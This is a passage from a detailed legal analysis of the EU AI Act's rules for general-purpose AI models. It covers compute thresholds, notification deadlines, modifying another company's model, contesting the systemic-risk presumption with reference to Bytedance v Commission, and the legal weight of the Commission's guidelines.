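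The classification therefore depends on the compute used for synthetic data generation. Recital 111 expressly includes this activity, so the company would have a weak case for leaving out all of it.

The provider would have a better case on details that come only from the guidelines. For example, it could accept that generation counts, but only for the 800 billion tokens it trained on. Generating these took 0.32 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 9.92 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The Commission would reject this calculation under paragraph 117, but recital 111 does not mention discarded samples. The Commission's best answer is that generating and filtering are a single activity meant to improve the model, which fits the recital's general wording.

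If the company makes all the synthetic text publicly accessible, the exception for public data in paragraph 119 removes the full 0.8 × 10^24 from the count, and the total falls to 9.6 × 10^24. The model's parameters and capabilities would stay the same. It is unclear when the data has to be public, but the company would have a stronger case if it published the text before training than if it did so after receiving a letter from the AI Office.

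The company should check its pre-training figure against its hardware records. Measured utilisation is much better evidence for this than an assumed figure. If the company used 5.9 million H100 chip-hours at 40% of the chips' theoretical maximum, the hardware method also gives 8.4 × 10^24. If it instead assumed 50%, as in the Commission's examples, the result would be 1.05 × 10^25, and pre-training alone would exceed the threshold.

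Paragraph 117 draws no distinction based on who owns the model that generated the synthetic text. But a customer that buys text from another company through an online service usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has, so it would have to make a reasoned estimate and record its method.

### When to estimate and when to notify

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, after a model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". Paragraph 29 repeats this. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the same two starting points for the deadline.

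The Commission explains the practical steps in paragraph 30. A provider should estimate the cumulative compute before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate meets the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then. If it doesn't, the provider should track actual and expected compute during training and afterwards.

Suppose the company in the example approves its training plan on 1 March, starts training on 1 April and intends to release the model in September. It knows from 1 March that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March, before training begins. If the estimate had been 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the company decided in July to add 6 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the total would exceed the threshold and the two weeks would start with the July decision.

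The Commission goes further than the Act by writing that a provider may have to notify early if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. Under the Act, the duty to notify early arises when the provider knows that the model will meet it. The two tests have the same result for a company with a fixed plan and reserved chips, but they differ for a company that has a 60% chance of getting enough chips to reach the compute threshold. On the wording of Article 52(1), that company doesn't yet know that its model will meet the requirement, but under the guidelines it may already have to notify.

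Early notification is also hard to reconcile with the definitions. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or development before their release. The Commission resolves this by looking at the company's intentions. Its *General FAQ* says the duty concerns models "to be placed on the EU market". The Commission also expected companies that had such models in training or planning on 2 August 2025, when the duties began, to notify it within two weeks of that date. This reading is sensible because the words "will be met" would otherwise have little effect. A company that trains a large model purely for research has a good argument that its two weeks start only when it decides to release the model.

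The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations (paragraph 31). Article 52(1) requires only "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the requirement, so the guidelines add detail that the Act leaves out. In the worked example, rounding 1.04 × 10^25 to two figures gives 1.0 × 10^25, which makes the model appear to be exactly at the threshold. The company should add the unrounded figure. It can also use the notification to argue that the model should not be in the systemic-risk class despite its compute.

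If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider (paragraph 43). The Article 55 duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the Commission designates it later.

### The 10^23 FLOP indicator

The indicator in paragraph 17 of whether a model is general-purpose uses the narrow count and covers only models that generate language or turn text into images or video. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission first proposed a threshold ten times lower, at 10^22, with no condition about the type of output.

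A model that predicts the weather or plays chess fails the test because of the output condition, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model that produces songs from written lyrics meets the condition because singing is a form of speech, but it is still outside Chapter V if songs are all it does well.

The indicator supplies a number that Article 3(63) lacks in its description of general-purpose models. The closest the Act comes to giving one is in recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. In self-supervision, a model learns from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word. The Commission converted the recital's parameter count into a compute figure by estimating how much developers typically use to train models of about that size. It lists eight anonymous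 examples in the annex, ranging from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Models A and C show that the recital and the indicator can give opposite results. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, almost four times the number recital 98 mentions, but it trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the indicator. Model C has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it reaches 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and exceeds the indicator.

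The Commission would probably start by treating a model like Model A as outside Chapter V, but recital 98, which comes from the legislators, suggests the opposite. Whether Chapter V applies depends on the definition, so the provider should check carefully what the model can do.

One paragraph of the July version described 10^23 as the threshold at which a model is "presumed" to be general-purpose. The version adopted in November refers to it as part of an indicative criterion. This is more accurate, because the Act contains no presumption at this level for a provider to rebut.

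### Modifying another company's model

Many companies take a finished model and train it further on their own data. According to Recital 97, this can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the company becomes that model's provider. Under the general test in paragraph 59 of the guidelines, it does so only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission took the idea from its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes.

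Under paragraph 60 of the guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally counts as the new provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. This fraction has no basis in the text of the Act.

Suppose a company downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 7 trillion tokens, using 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the company would reach the one-third compute threshold after training on about 2.3 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the model on 50 billion tokens of legal documents would use 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the original compute, so the company wouldn't become a provider. It would become one if it continued training the model on 3 trillion tokens of general text, which would use 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 43% of the original compute.

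Even then, it has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added (paragraph 65, in line with recital 109). If it is based outside the EU, it also has to appoint a representative in the EU.

Companies that can't find out or estimate the original compute must use substitute figures (paragraph 61). If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other models it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The second figure is so low that the company in the example above would reach it after about 79 billion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. Estimating the original compute from parameter and token counts is therefore worthwhile if the developer has published them.

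The main weakness of the one-third rule is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on capabilities using far less than a third of the original compute. Such a modification falls below the threshold but may still be caught by the general test in paragraph 59. The FAQ obscures this by presenting the one-third figure as the rule itself, when the guidelines treat it only as an indication. A company that knows it has greatly changed a model's capabilities therefore shouldn't rely on the number alone.

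There is also a gap between this rule and the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it using 2 × 10^24. The modification is 22% of the original compute, so under paragraph 60 the second company isn't a provider. But the finished model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, because paragraph 118 includes the compute that trained the original weights. The compute presumption therefore applies to the model, although its original developer never crossed the threshold and may not know about the modification. The same can happen with any original above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The second company should probably be treated as the provider, since moving a model into the systemic-risk class is hard to describe as an insignificant change. It should raise the matter with the AI Office before release.

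If a model already has systemic risk, a company that modifies it with more than a third of the original compute must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties, because the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities (paragraphs 67 and 68). This presumption usually adds little, since the combined compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP anyway. It matters when the Commission designated the original model despite its lower compute. For example, if that model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification took 2 × 10^24, the total is only 6 × 10^24. Article 51(2) doesn't presume high-impact capabilities at that level, so the presumption exists only in the guidelines.

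This applies only if another company counts as the one modifying the model. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer may keep control of the weights. The Commission treats that control as an important factor and decides case by case. If it considers the developer to be the one modifying the model, the developer must add the extra training compute to the original model's total.

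### Common errors

- **Counting only the final training run.** In the worked example, a company that counted only pre-training would report 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth too little, and would wrongly conclude that it didn't have to notify.
- **Using all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model.** These models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the shortcut for dense models doesn't fit. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. With all the parameters in the formula, the result would be 1.2 × 10^26, twenty times too high.
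- **Using the wrong maximum speed for a chip.** Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. A company that trains at 8-bit but enters the 16-bit speed, with utilisation measured against the 8-bit maximum, reports about half the true figure.
- **Subtracting the margin.** A provider with an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can't deduct 30% and treat the model as below the threshold.
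- **Confusing a total with a speed.** A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips can perform at most about 10^19 operations per second. That is far below 10^25, but running at full speed the cluster would reach 10^25 in less than 12 days.
- **Leaving out the base model.** A company that builds on open weights and counts only its own training may miss the 10^25 threshold entirely.
- **Notifying after release.** The company in the example had to notify by 15 March. If it waited until its September launch, it would be more than five months late.

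## Contesting the presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities

A company whose model will exceed 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, but Article 52(2) lets it argue in the notification that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. The wording of that paragraph doesn't match the presumption of high-impact capabilities that the company would be contesting. The Commission has partly addressed this mismatch with language from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on very large online platforms.

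### The procedure in Article 52

The provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated that the model presents no such risks, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject the arguments, and the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

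The Act sets no deadline for this decision. The European Commission covers such arguments in paragraphs 32 to 40 of its guidelines as adopted in November 2025 (33 to 41 in the July 2025 text). In paragraph 35 (36 in the July text), it commits to sending the provider a draft decision, hearing the provider's response and giving it access to the file before rejecting the arguments. It also commits to giving reasons whether it accepts or rejects them.

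Filing arguments doesn't suspend the Article 55 duties (paragraph 40). If a company notifies in March and has no answer when it releases the model in September, it must comply as though the Commission had rejected its arguments. If the Commission later accepts them, the duties end on the day the company learns of the decision. The company must notify again if the facts change substantially or if the Commission relied on seriously incomplete or incorrect information, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The Commission can also still designate the model on the Annex XIII criteria.

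A model can enter the class in several ways, and the provider's options depend on which one applies:

| How the model enters the class | When the Article 55 duties start | How the provider can contest it with the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| It exceeds 10^25 FLOP and the provider notifies | When the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) | Arguments filed with the notification, Article 52(2) |
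| It exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider fails to notify and the Commission designates it, Article 52(1) | The same moment, even if the designation comes later | No express procedure |
| The Commission designates it on the Annex XIII criteria, Article 52(4) | When the provider learns of the decision | Request for reassessment after six months, Article 52(5) |

A request for reassessment must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. A sharp fall in the number of business users would qualify, but an error in the Commission's original benchmark tests probably would not, because it predates the designation, so the provider would have to raise it in court. The Commission must take the request into account, but Article 52(5) provides only that it "may" reassess the model. If it keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

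The Commission can reopen its acceptance of a provider's arguments when the facts change, but Article 52 gives the provider no matching right to reopen a rejection. Suppose a company predicts before training that its model will lack high-impact capabilities, the Commission isn't convinced, and the finished model does lack them. The company can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it can't rely on Article 52(5), which covers only models designated under Article 52(4).

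The Commission can also designate models far below the compute threshold. In an FAQ on AI agents, it writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" under Annex XIII, although it calls its views on agents preliminary. The provider of a small model that can operate other software for long periods should therefore not assume that low compute rules out designation.

### Whether the argument is about capabilities or risk

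Article 51(2) creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Article 52(2) allows the provider of a model that "meets the condition" in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities, to argue that the model presents no systemic risks. Read literally, Article 52(2) is for a provider that accepts that its model is among the most capable but denies that it presents systemic risks. A provider that believes its model is not that capable would be making a different argument, that the model never met the condition.

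Under Recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a model that meets the threshold "should be presumed" to be a model with systemic risk. This wording omits the intermediate step of high-impact capabilities, so arguing about risk looks like the natural way to contest the presumption. But a recital can't change Article 51(2), which presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

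The difference affects which models can leave the class. Suppose one company spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a badly planned training run. The resulting model is well behind the leaders, but 50 million people use it. Another company has one of the best models in the world and licenses it to three research hospitals.

If only capabilities matter, the first model leaves the class and the second stays in. If risk matters, the first model still leaves, because Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The definition also requires that harm can spread at scale, so the second company can argue that harm from its model can't. The risk reading therefore allows the capability argument and others as well.

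In paragraph 33 of the adopted guidelines, the Commission accepts the capability argument, for the same reason. This is the better reading because otherwise the Act would contain a presumption about capabilities but no procedure for disproving it, and a provider with a weak model could only stay silent and risk a fine.

The Commission's rule on timing fits this reading less well. If a model never had high-impact capabilities, it never met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and the Article 55 duties should never have applied. Yet the Commission lifts those duties only from the date of its decision. That makes sense for a powerful model that turns out to be harmless, but not for one that never had high-impact capabilities. The Commission could answer that a presumption holds until rebutted. A provider facing a fine for the period before the Commission accepted its arguments would still have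 a serious defence, though it would be reckless to rely on it in advance.

The word "exceptionally" causes a similar difficulty. It is reasonable to expect all but exceptional cases of the most advanced models to present systemic risks, but much less obvious that all but exceptional models above 10^25 FLOP are among the most advanced, given that Epoch AI had already counted 33 models above that threshold by mid-2025. A provider could argue that its model is typical of those above the threshold and still lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission would probably reply that Article 51(3) provides for raising an outdated threshold, and that it shouldn't have to correct the threshold through individual rebuttals.

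### Evidence the Commission accepts

Under paragraph 34, a provider should include what it knows about the capabilities its model has or will have, including actual or forecast benchmark results. A forecast can come from a scaling analysis, in which a developer trains several smaller models, measures how their scores rise with compute, and uses the trend to predict the planned model's score. The Commission also strongly advises including any other information relevant to capabilities, such as the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the provider selected the training data, and which tools the model will use.

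This fits the Act well, because Article 51(1)(a) refers to benchmarks and a provider that has to notify before training can offer only a forecast. But a provider that wants to avoid the Article 55 duties has a reason to forecast low, so the Commission will probably want to see the data behind the curve and how accurate the provider's earlier forecasts were.

The date of the comparison puts providers at a disadvantage. Paragraph 38 refers to the most advanced models "at the time of notification". If a company notifies the Commission in March and releases its model in September, the Commission would compare that model with the most advanced models of March. Better models will probably have come out by September, so a model that is already behind at its release could still count as one of the most advanced. A provider could argue that the Commission should use the release date instead.

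Under the same paragraph, the Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. This could be a problem for a model like Llama 3.1-405B, which had the same estimated compute as GPT-4o but a much lower benchmark score. Compute is legitimate evidence of what a model can probably do, but it should carry little weight once reliable test results exist, because the provider is trying to show that the compute is misleading.

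### Safeguards and the limits of the risk argument

Paragraph 39 deals with providers that admit their model has high-impact capabilities but deny that it poses systemic risk. They can't rely on risk mitigations, whether in place or planned, to support that claim. The Commission reasons that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

The structure of the Act supports this. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. If mitigation took a model out of the class, a provider could end that duty by complying with it once, and nothing in Article 55 would oblige it to maintain the safeguards.

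There are two textual arguments on the other side. First, the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up version shows, so a safeguard that makes harm much less likely reduces the risk. Second, the "specific characteristics" in Article 52(2) could include a safeguard built into the model, arguably including a tendency to refuse dangerous requests that is trained into its parameters. A filter that blocks such requests on the provider's servers is not a characteristic of the model.

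Removing material from the training data is a harder case. Suppose a company leaves out all detailed virology papers so that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen. Data selection is relevant evidence of capabilities under paragraph 34, but a measure against risk doesn't count under paragraph 39. The Commission doesn't explain how to treat data selection that is also a measure against risk.

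It is sensible to distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but refuses to use it. Users may get around a refusal, but they can't easily extract knowledge the model doesn't have. The company in this example should therefore present its data selection as evidence about capabilities and support it with test results. Even so, a gap in virology may not be enough to rebut the presumption if the model matches the most advanced models in everything else.

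With safeguards excluded, a provider has little left to argue on risk alone, and the Commission gives no example of such an argument that would succeed. Limited distribution is the obvious candidate, since the definition of systemic risk includes reach and the potential to spread. But distribution depends on the company's business decisions, and a company with three hospital customers could sign up thousands more the following week. Its argument would be stronger if it could point to something in the model itself that prevents wider use. The Commission accepts in principle that a powerful model may present no systemic risk. If it rejected every such argument in practice, a provider could fairly object that Article 52(2) no longer covered the case its wording describes.

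### Bytedance v Commission

The closest court case concerns TikTok. Under the DMA, the Commission designates "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms are important gateways between businesses and their customers. A company that meets certain thresholds for size and user numbers is presumed to be a gatekeeper, but it can file "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to show that "exceptionally" it doesn't meet the underlying requirements. Article 52(2) of the AI Act uses nearly the same words.

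The facts come from the General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024). ByteDance, TikTok's owner, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. Its worldwide market value exceeded the €75 billion threshold, and TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, above the threshold of 45 million. ByteDance argued that most of its value came from China and that its EU turnover was low. It also described TikTok as a challenger whose users were often on rival networks too. On 5 September 2023 the Commission rejected these arguments and designated ByteDance under the DMA without opening a market investigation, the procedure for examining a company's case more closely.

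ByteDance argued in court that doubts or prima facie evidence (evidence that is enough at first sight) should have led to an investigation, but the General Court disagreed. Under Article 3(5) of the DMA, arguments must "manifestly" call the presumptions into question. The Court concluded from that word and from "exceptionally", which is also in Article 3(5), that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are open to question, but doesn't have to disprove them conclusively.

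The ruling was more favourable to companies on the kind of evidence allowed. The Commission can't dismiss an argument that relates directly to the presumptions merely because it contains no figures. The Court also refused to limit the evidence on one presumption to the number of years for which ByteDance had met the thresholds, because that would have made the presumption impossible to rebut.

ByteDance lost its challenge to the Commission's decision on 17 July 2024. The Commission made some errors, but they did not affect the lawfulness of the decision, according to *Digital Markets Act* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. One error was treating ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*.

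ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the judges, recommended that they dismiss the appeal. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Biondi kept the standard of a high degree of plausibility and said it requires arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi added that the Commission must open an investigation once a company meets that standard. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and doesn't bind the judges. Courthouse News reported after the hearing that the final judgment would come at an unspecified later date.

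Other companies have succeeded under the same provision. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser outright, and accepted Apple's about iMessage and Microsoft's about Bing, Edge and its advertising service after investigations. Competitors may still challenge such decisions in court. Opera, which makes a competing browser, challenged the decision on Edge and lost in September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*.

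### How far the case applies to AI models

The Commission plainly had the DMA in mind when it wrote the guidelines. Paragraph 33, which puts the burden of producing evidence on the provider, closely follows recital 23 of the DMA. Paragraph 36 requires arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a phrase that appears in Article 3(5) of the DMA but not in Article 52 of the AI Act.

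The General Court's rulings on the burden of proof and on evidence under the DMA both carry over to the AI Act. The first does so easily, since Article 52(2) also requires the provider to demonstrate its case. On evidence, if the Commission rejected a provider's benchmark results simply because the model had used a great deal of compute, the compute presumption would be impossible to rebut in practice, an outcome the General Court refused to accept for the DMA.

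The case also shows the risk of not filing everything at once. The General Court held that ByteDance could not present rebuttal evidence for the first time in court, and Schrepel reports that Biondi would require all such evidence to accompany the notification. Article 52(2) also uses the phrase "with its notification". A strict rule would be harsher for AI providers than for platforms, because a platform can report its user numbers for past years, while an AI provider may have to notify before it has trained the model. The provider should file its forecasts, state when test results will follow, and send those results before the Commission decides.

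The standard of proof is harder to transfer. The General Court based it on two words, and Article 52 contains only one of them, "exceptionally". Biondi called the General Court's use of that word "unfortunate", which makes it a weak basis for importing the whole standard. But Article 52(2) requires arguments that "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, and demonstrating something sounds harder than calling it into question. ByteDance made a similar point at the appeal hearing, where it described the DMA sentence most like Article 52(2) as the stricter of two tests. The Commission maintained that there was only one test.

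The procedures also differ. Under the DMA, a company that meets the standard can get a closer investigation before the final decision. The AI Act has no such intermediate stage, so the same standard in the guidelines would decide the whole case. The guidelines don't make clear whether the Commission must accept arguments that manifestly call the presumption into question without fully disproving it. The Commission could at least request more information or test the model before deciding.

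The DMA thresholds are also a more direct measure of what they are meant to show than training compute is of capability. A platform with 125 million users is very likely to matter to businesses that want to reach those users. Compute becomes a weaker sign of capability as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. This is a reason to give reliable test results more weight than ByteDance's arguments received.

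A court would probably expect solid evidence from the provider, but it would need a better reason than the guidelines to adopt the DMA standard unchanged. If a finished model scores far below the leading models on a broad set of tests, its provider should succeed under either standard. The exact wording of the standard matters most when the model is close to the leading ones, or when it is unfinished and its capabilities can only be forecast.

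### Notifications, designations and the public list

It is unclear whether any provider has filed arguments under Article 52(2) or whether the Commission has designated any model. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish notifications or its decisions on them, so either could have happened without the public knowing.

The European Commission writes in an FAQ on its enforcement powers that the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025 and has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

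The AI Office must therefore already have a working view of which providers have such models. A company that receives the additional questions but thinks its model doesn't belong in the class should check what it filed with its notification. If it filed no arguments, the Commission may say it is too late to submit any.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list. A model's classification under Article 51(1)(a) doesn't depend on the list, so a business that builds on someone else's model can't treat its absence from the list as proof that it isn't classified as having systemic risk. The business should ask the provider whether it has notified the Commission, and whether the Commission has accepted any arguments against the classification.

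## Deciding how much weight the guidelines carry

The European Commission writes in paragraph 9 of its guidelines that they are "not binding for providers" and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but still has to assess each case on its own facts.

The paragraph leaves open whether the Commission has to follow the guidelines, and what national authorities and courts should do with them. The EU courts have dealt with both questions in cases about older guidelines, including cases on pipe cartels and bicycle parts. The answers to the two questions differ so much that a provider should first ask who will decide its dispute. For example, relying on the exception in paragraph 119 for the compute used to train a parent model is a good argument in a letter to the AI Office but a poor one before the Court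 of Justice.

### When the Commission has to follow its own guidelines

The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), C-189/02 P. The Commission had fined several companies for running a cartel in district heating pipes. It calculated the fines using a method it had published in guidelines only after the infringements. The companies objected that the Commission had applied the method retroactively and that they had been entitled to expect fines at the old level.

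The companies lost, but the Court held that the guidelines had legal effects for the Commission. An institution that publishes rules of conduct for outsiders and announces that it will apply them limits its own discretion. If it departs from them, it risks breaching general principles of law such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations. The competition regulation was still the legal basis for the fines, but the guidelines set the method the Commission had bound itself to use. In the same line of cases, the Court held that an authority may depart from such rules in an individual case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment.

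Paragraph 9 is an announcement of this kind. Suppose a provider estimates its training compute at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and better data later puts the true figure at 1.05 × 10^25. The error is about 17% of the estimate, well within the 30% that paragraph 120 allows. If the Commission had accepted an error of the same size from a competitor but fined this provider for not notifying at the start, it would have to explain the difference in treatment.

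*Tadej Kotnik and Others v Državni zbor Republike Slovenije* (2016), C-526/14, a Court of Justice of the European Union case, concerned a bank rescue. In December 2013 the Bank of Slovenia wrote off the shares and subordinated debt of five banks it had found to be short of capital. Subordinated debt is debt that a bank repays only after its ordinary debts. The Commission approved State aid for the banks the next day. Under its Banking Communication, a set of guidelines on such aid, approval normally depended on investors taking losses of this kind. When the Slovenian law behind the write-offs was challenged, the country's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the communication was binding on Member States.

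The Court answered that it was not. If a Member State proposes aid that meets the conditions in the communication, the Commission must as a general rule approve it. A Member State can also propose aid that doesn't meet them, and the Commission must then examine the exceptional circumstances the state relies on and give reasons if it refuses.

Under this ruling, a company that stays within the guidelines can normally expect the Commission to accept its position, and a company outside them can still ask for an individual assessment. Suppose a company continues training an open model on technical manuals, using 40% of the original compute, and tests show that the model is no more capable or general than before. Paragraph 60 suggests that the company has become the provider of a new model, because 40% is more than a third. The Commission must still consider the test results and, if they don't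 persuade it, explain why.

### Whether the Commission can bind itself to a definition

In both cases the law left the Commission a choice. The competition regulation set limits for fines but no exact amounts, and the Treaty allows but does not require the Commission to approve aid for a serious economic disturbance. Guidelines can narrow that kind of choice. But whether a model has high-impact capabilities, or whether certain compute was "used for its training", depends on what the Act means, which the Commission isn't free to choose.

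If the Commission misreads the Act, publishing that reading in guidelines doesn't make it correct. The Court held in *Thyssen* (1983) that no official can validly promise not to apply EU law, so nobody can base a legitimate expectation on such a promise. A company also can't rely on equal treatment to avoid a rule that the Commission wrongly failed to apply to a competitor.

*Expedia* (C-226/11) points the other way. The French railway company SNCF and the travel website Expedia had set up a joint online agency, and the French competition authority fined both. Competition law prohibits an agreement only if it restricts competition appreciably, and Expedia relied on the Commission's "de minimis" notice, which sets numerical thresholds for that test. As Soulier Avocats explains, the notice treats an agreement's effect as not appreciable if competitors have a combined market share of no more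 than 10%, or if companies that don't compete with each other have no more than 15% each.

According to JD Supra, the Court held that this notice limited the Commission's own discretion, on the same grounds as in *Dansk Rørindustri*. The 10^23 FLOP indicator also gives a numerical measure for a legal concept. If the Commission must respect its market-share figures, it probably cannot ignore its compute figures at will.

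These rulings are consistent if we separate the duty from the penalty. The Act alone determines whether a provider had a duty to notify. But under Article 101 the Commission "may" fine a provider that broke its duties intentionally or negligently, so it can choose whether to fine and how much. The guidelines can limit that choice. They also bear on negligence, because it is hard to call a company careless for counting compute the way the Commission told it to.

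A company might train a small model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP to imitate a parent model trained with 10^26. If the Commission later concluded that the parent's compute counts too, the small model's total would rise to 1.04 × 10^26. The Commission could then require the company to notify it and to meet the Article 55 duties from then on. But it would struggle to defend a fine for the years in which the company had followed paragraph 119.

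This protection is useful only where the guidelines are more generous than the Act. Where they are stricter, as on early notification, a provider can argue directly from the wording of the Act. The Commission can't rely on its guidelines to defend the stricter test, because it can use them to limit its own powers but not to impose new duties on others.

### Which statements create a legitimate expectation

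The protection of legitimate expectations is narrower than it sounds. In *Kotnik* the Court required "precise, unconditional and consistent assurances" from authorised and reliable sources, and the investors had received none. The Commission had not demanded losses from creditors like them in the first years of the financial crisis, but the Court refused to treat that leniency as an assurance. AI is plainly a field that needs constant adjustment, and the Court added that, particularly in such fields, businesses can't count on an existing situation continuing when the institutions have discretion to change it.

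Many passages in the guidelines are too qualified to meet this test. The Commission allows for exceptions to the 10^23 FLOP indicator and warns in paragraph 16 that its approach may change. A company whose model used 9 × 10^22 FLOP therefore has no assurance that it is outside Chapter V. The list of exclusions in paragraph 119 is more definite, so a provider that leaves out the compute it spent on purely diagnostic tests is doing what the Commission wrote that it could do.

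A written answer from the AI Office about a particular model would carry even more weight, if the company had disclosed all the relevant facts and the answer contained no reservations. An official's remark at a conference would carry very little.

In *Dansk Rørindustri* the Court considered whether the Commission could change its fining guidelines and apply the new version to old conduct. It treated the guidelines as "law" under the ban on retroactive punishment in the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Commission could apply its new method to old infringements only if the companies could reasonably have foreseen the change. The Court found that they could, because effective competition policy requires the Commission to be able to raise fines at any time within the legal limits. It also expected professional businesses to take legal advice about such risks.

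An AI provider would have a better case than the pipe companies, which had joined a cartel and argued about the level of the fine. A provider that had relied on the exception for parent models would discover only afterwards that it had breached a duty, and the Court stated that the ban on retroactivity can also cover a new interpretation of what counts as an offence. The Commission would reply that it had announced future reviews in paragraph 9. That is a good answer for models released after a change, but a provider can hardly work out from a general warning which of its present practices will become infringements.

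### National authorities and courts

Only the Commission enforces Chapter V, but national courts and authorities may still have to apply its definitions. A German court might hear a contract dispute in which a software company claims that its supplier promised a model without systemic risk. A national authority supervising an AI system may need to know which company is the provider of the model inside it.

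The starting point for such a court is *Grimaldi* (C-322/88), decided in 1989. Salvatore Grimaldi wanted the Belgian Occupational Diseases Fund to recognise a hand condition that was not on the national list. In the 1960s the Commission had recommended a longer, European list, and a Brussels labour court asked the European Court of Justice whether he could rely on it. The Court held that recommendations are not binding but that national courts are "bound to take them into consideration", especially where a recommendation supplements binding EU rules or helps to interpret national measures that implement it.

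*Expedia* is less demanding. The European Court of Justice (2012) ruled that a national competition authority can act against an agreement below the thresholds in the Commission's notice if the agreement appreciably restricts competition. The authority may take the thresholds into account but doesn't have to. The Centre for Competition Policy (2013) called it unsurprising and uncontroversial that the notice does not bind Member States. More controversially, the Court also held that an agreement with an anti-competitive object appreciably restricts competition whatever the market shares. Lexgo's *European Court of Justice simplifies classic case law* presents this as the main result of the case. So even if Expedia was below the Commission's thresholds, as it argued, that did not help it.

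The two judgments concern different kinds of text. The Treaty lists recommendations among its legal acts, and they are addressed to others, whereas the notice mainly explained how the Commission would use its own powers. The AI guidelines resemble both, since they interpret definitions that everyone must apply and also announce an enforcement policy. A national court would be wise to follow *Grimaldi* and consider the guidelines, then give reasons if it disagrees. It could not treat their thresholds of 10^23 FLOP or a third of the original compute as rules that decide the case.

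In paragraph 7, the Commission also says the guidelines apply only to the AI Act, not to other EU laws, including those on liability. They are therefore a poor source for deciding who is liable when someone sues over damage caused by an AI product.

The Act gives guidelines one express role at national level. Under Article 99(1), Member States must lay down penalties for infringements and ensure that they are properly implemented, "taking into account the guidelines issued by the Commission pursuant to Article 96". This resembles the duty in *Grimaldi*, in that a Member State must consider the guidelines but can reach a different result. A national authority that fined a company for something the Commission had described as lawful would at least need to explain why.

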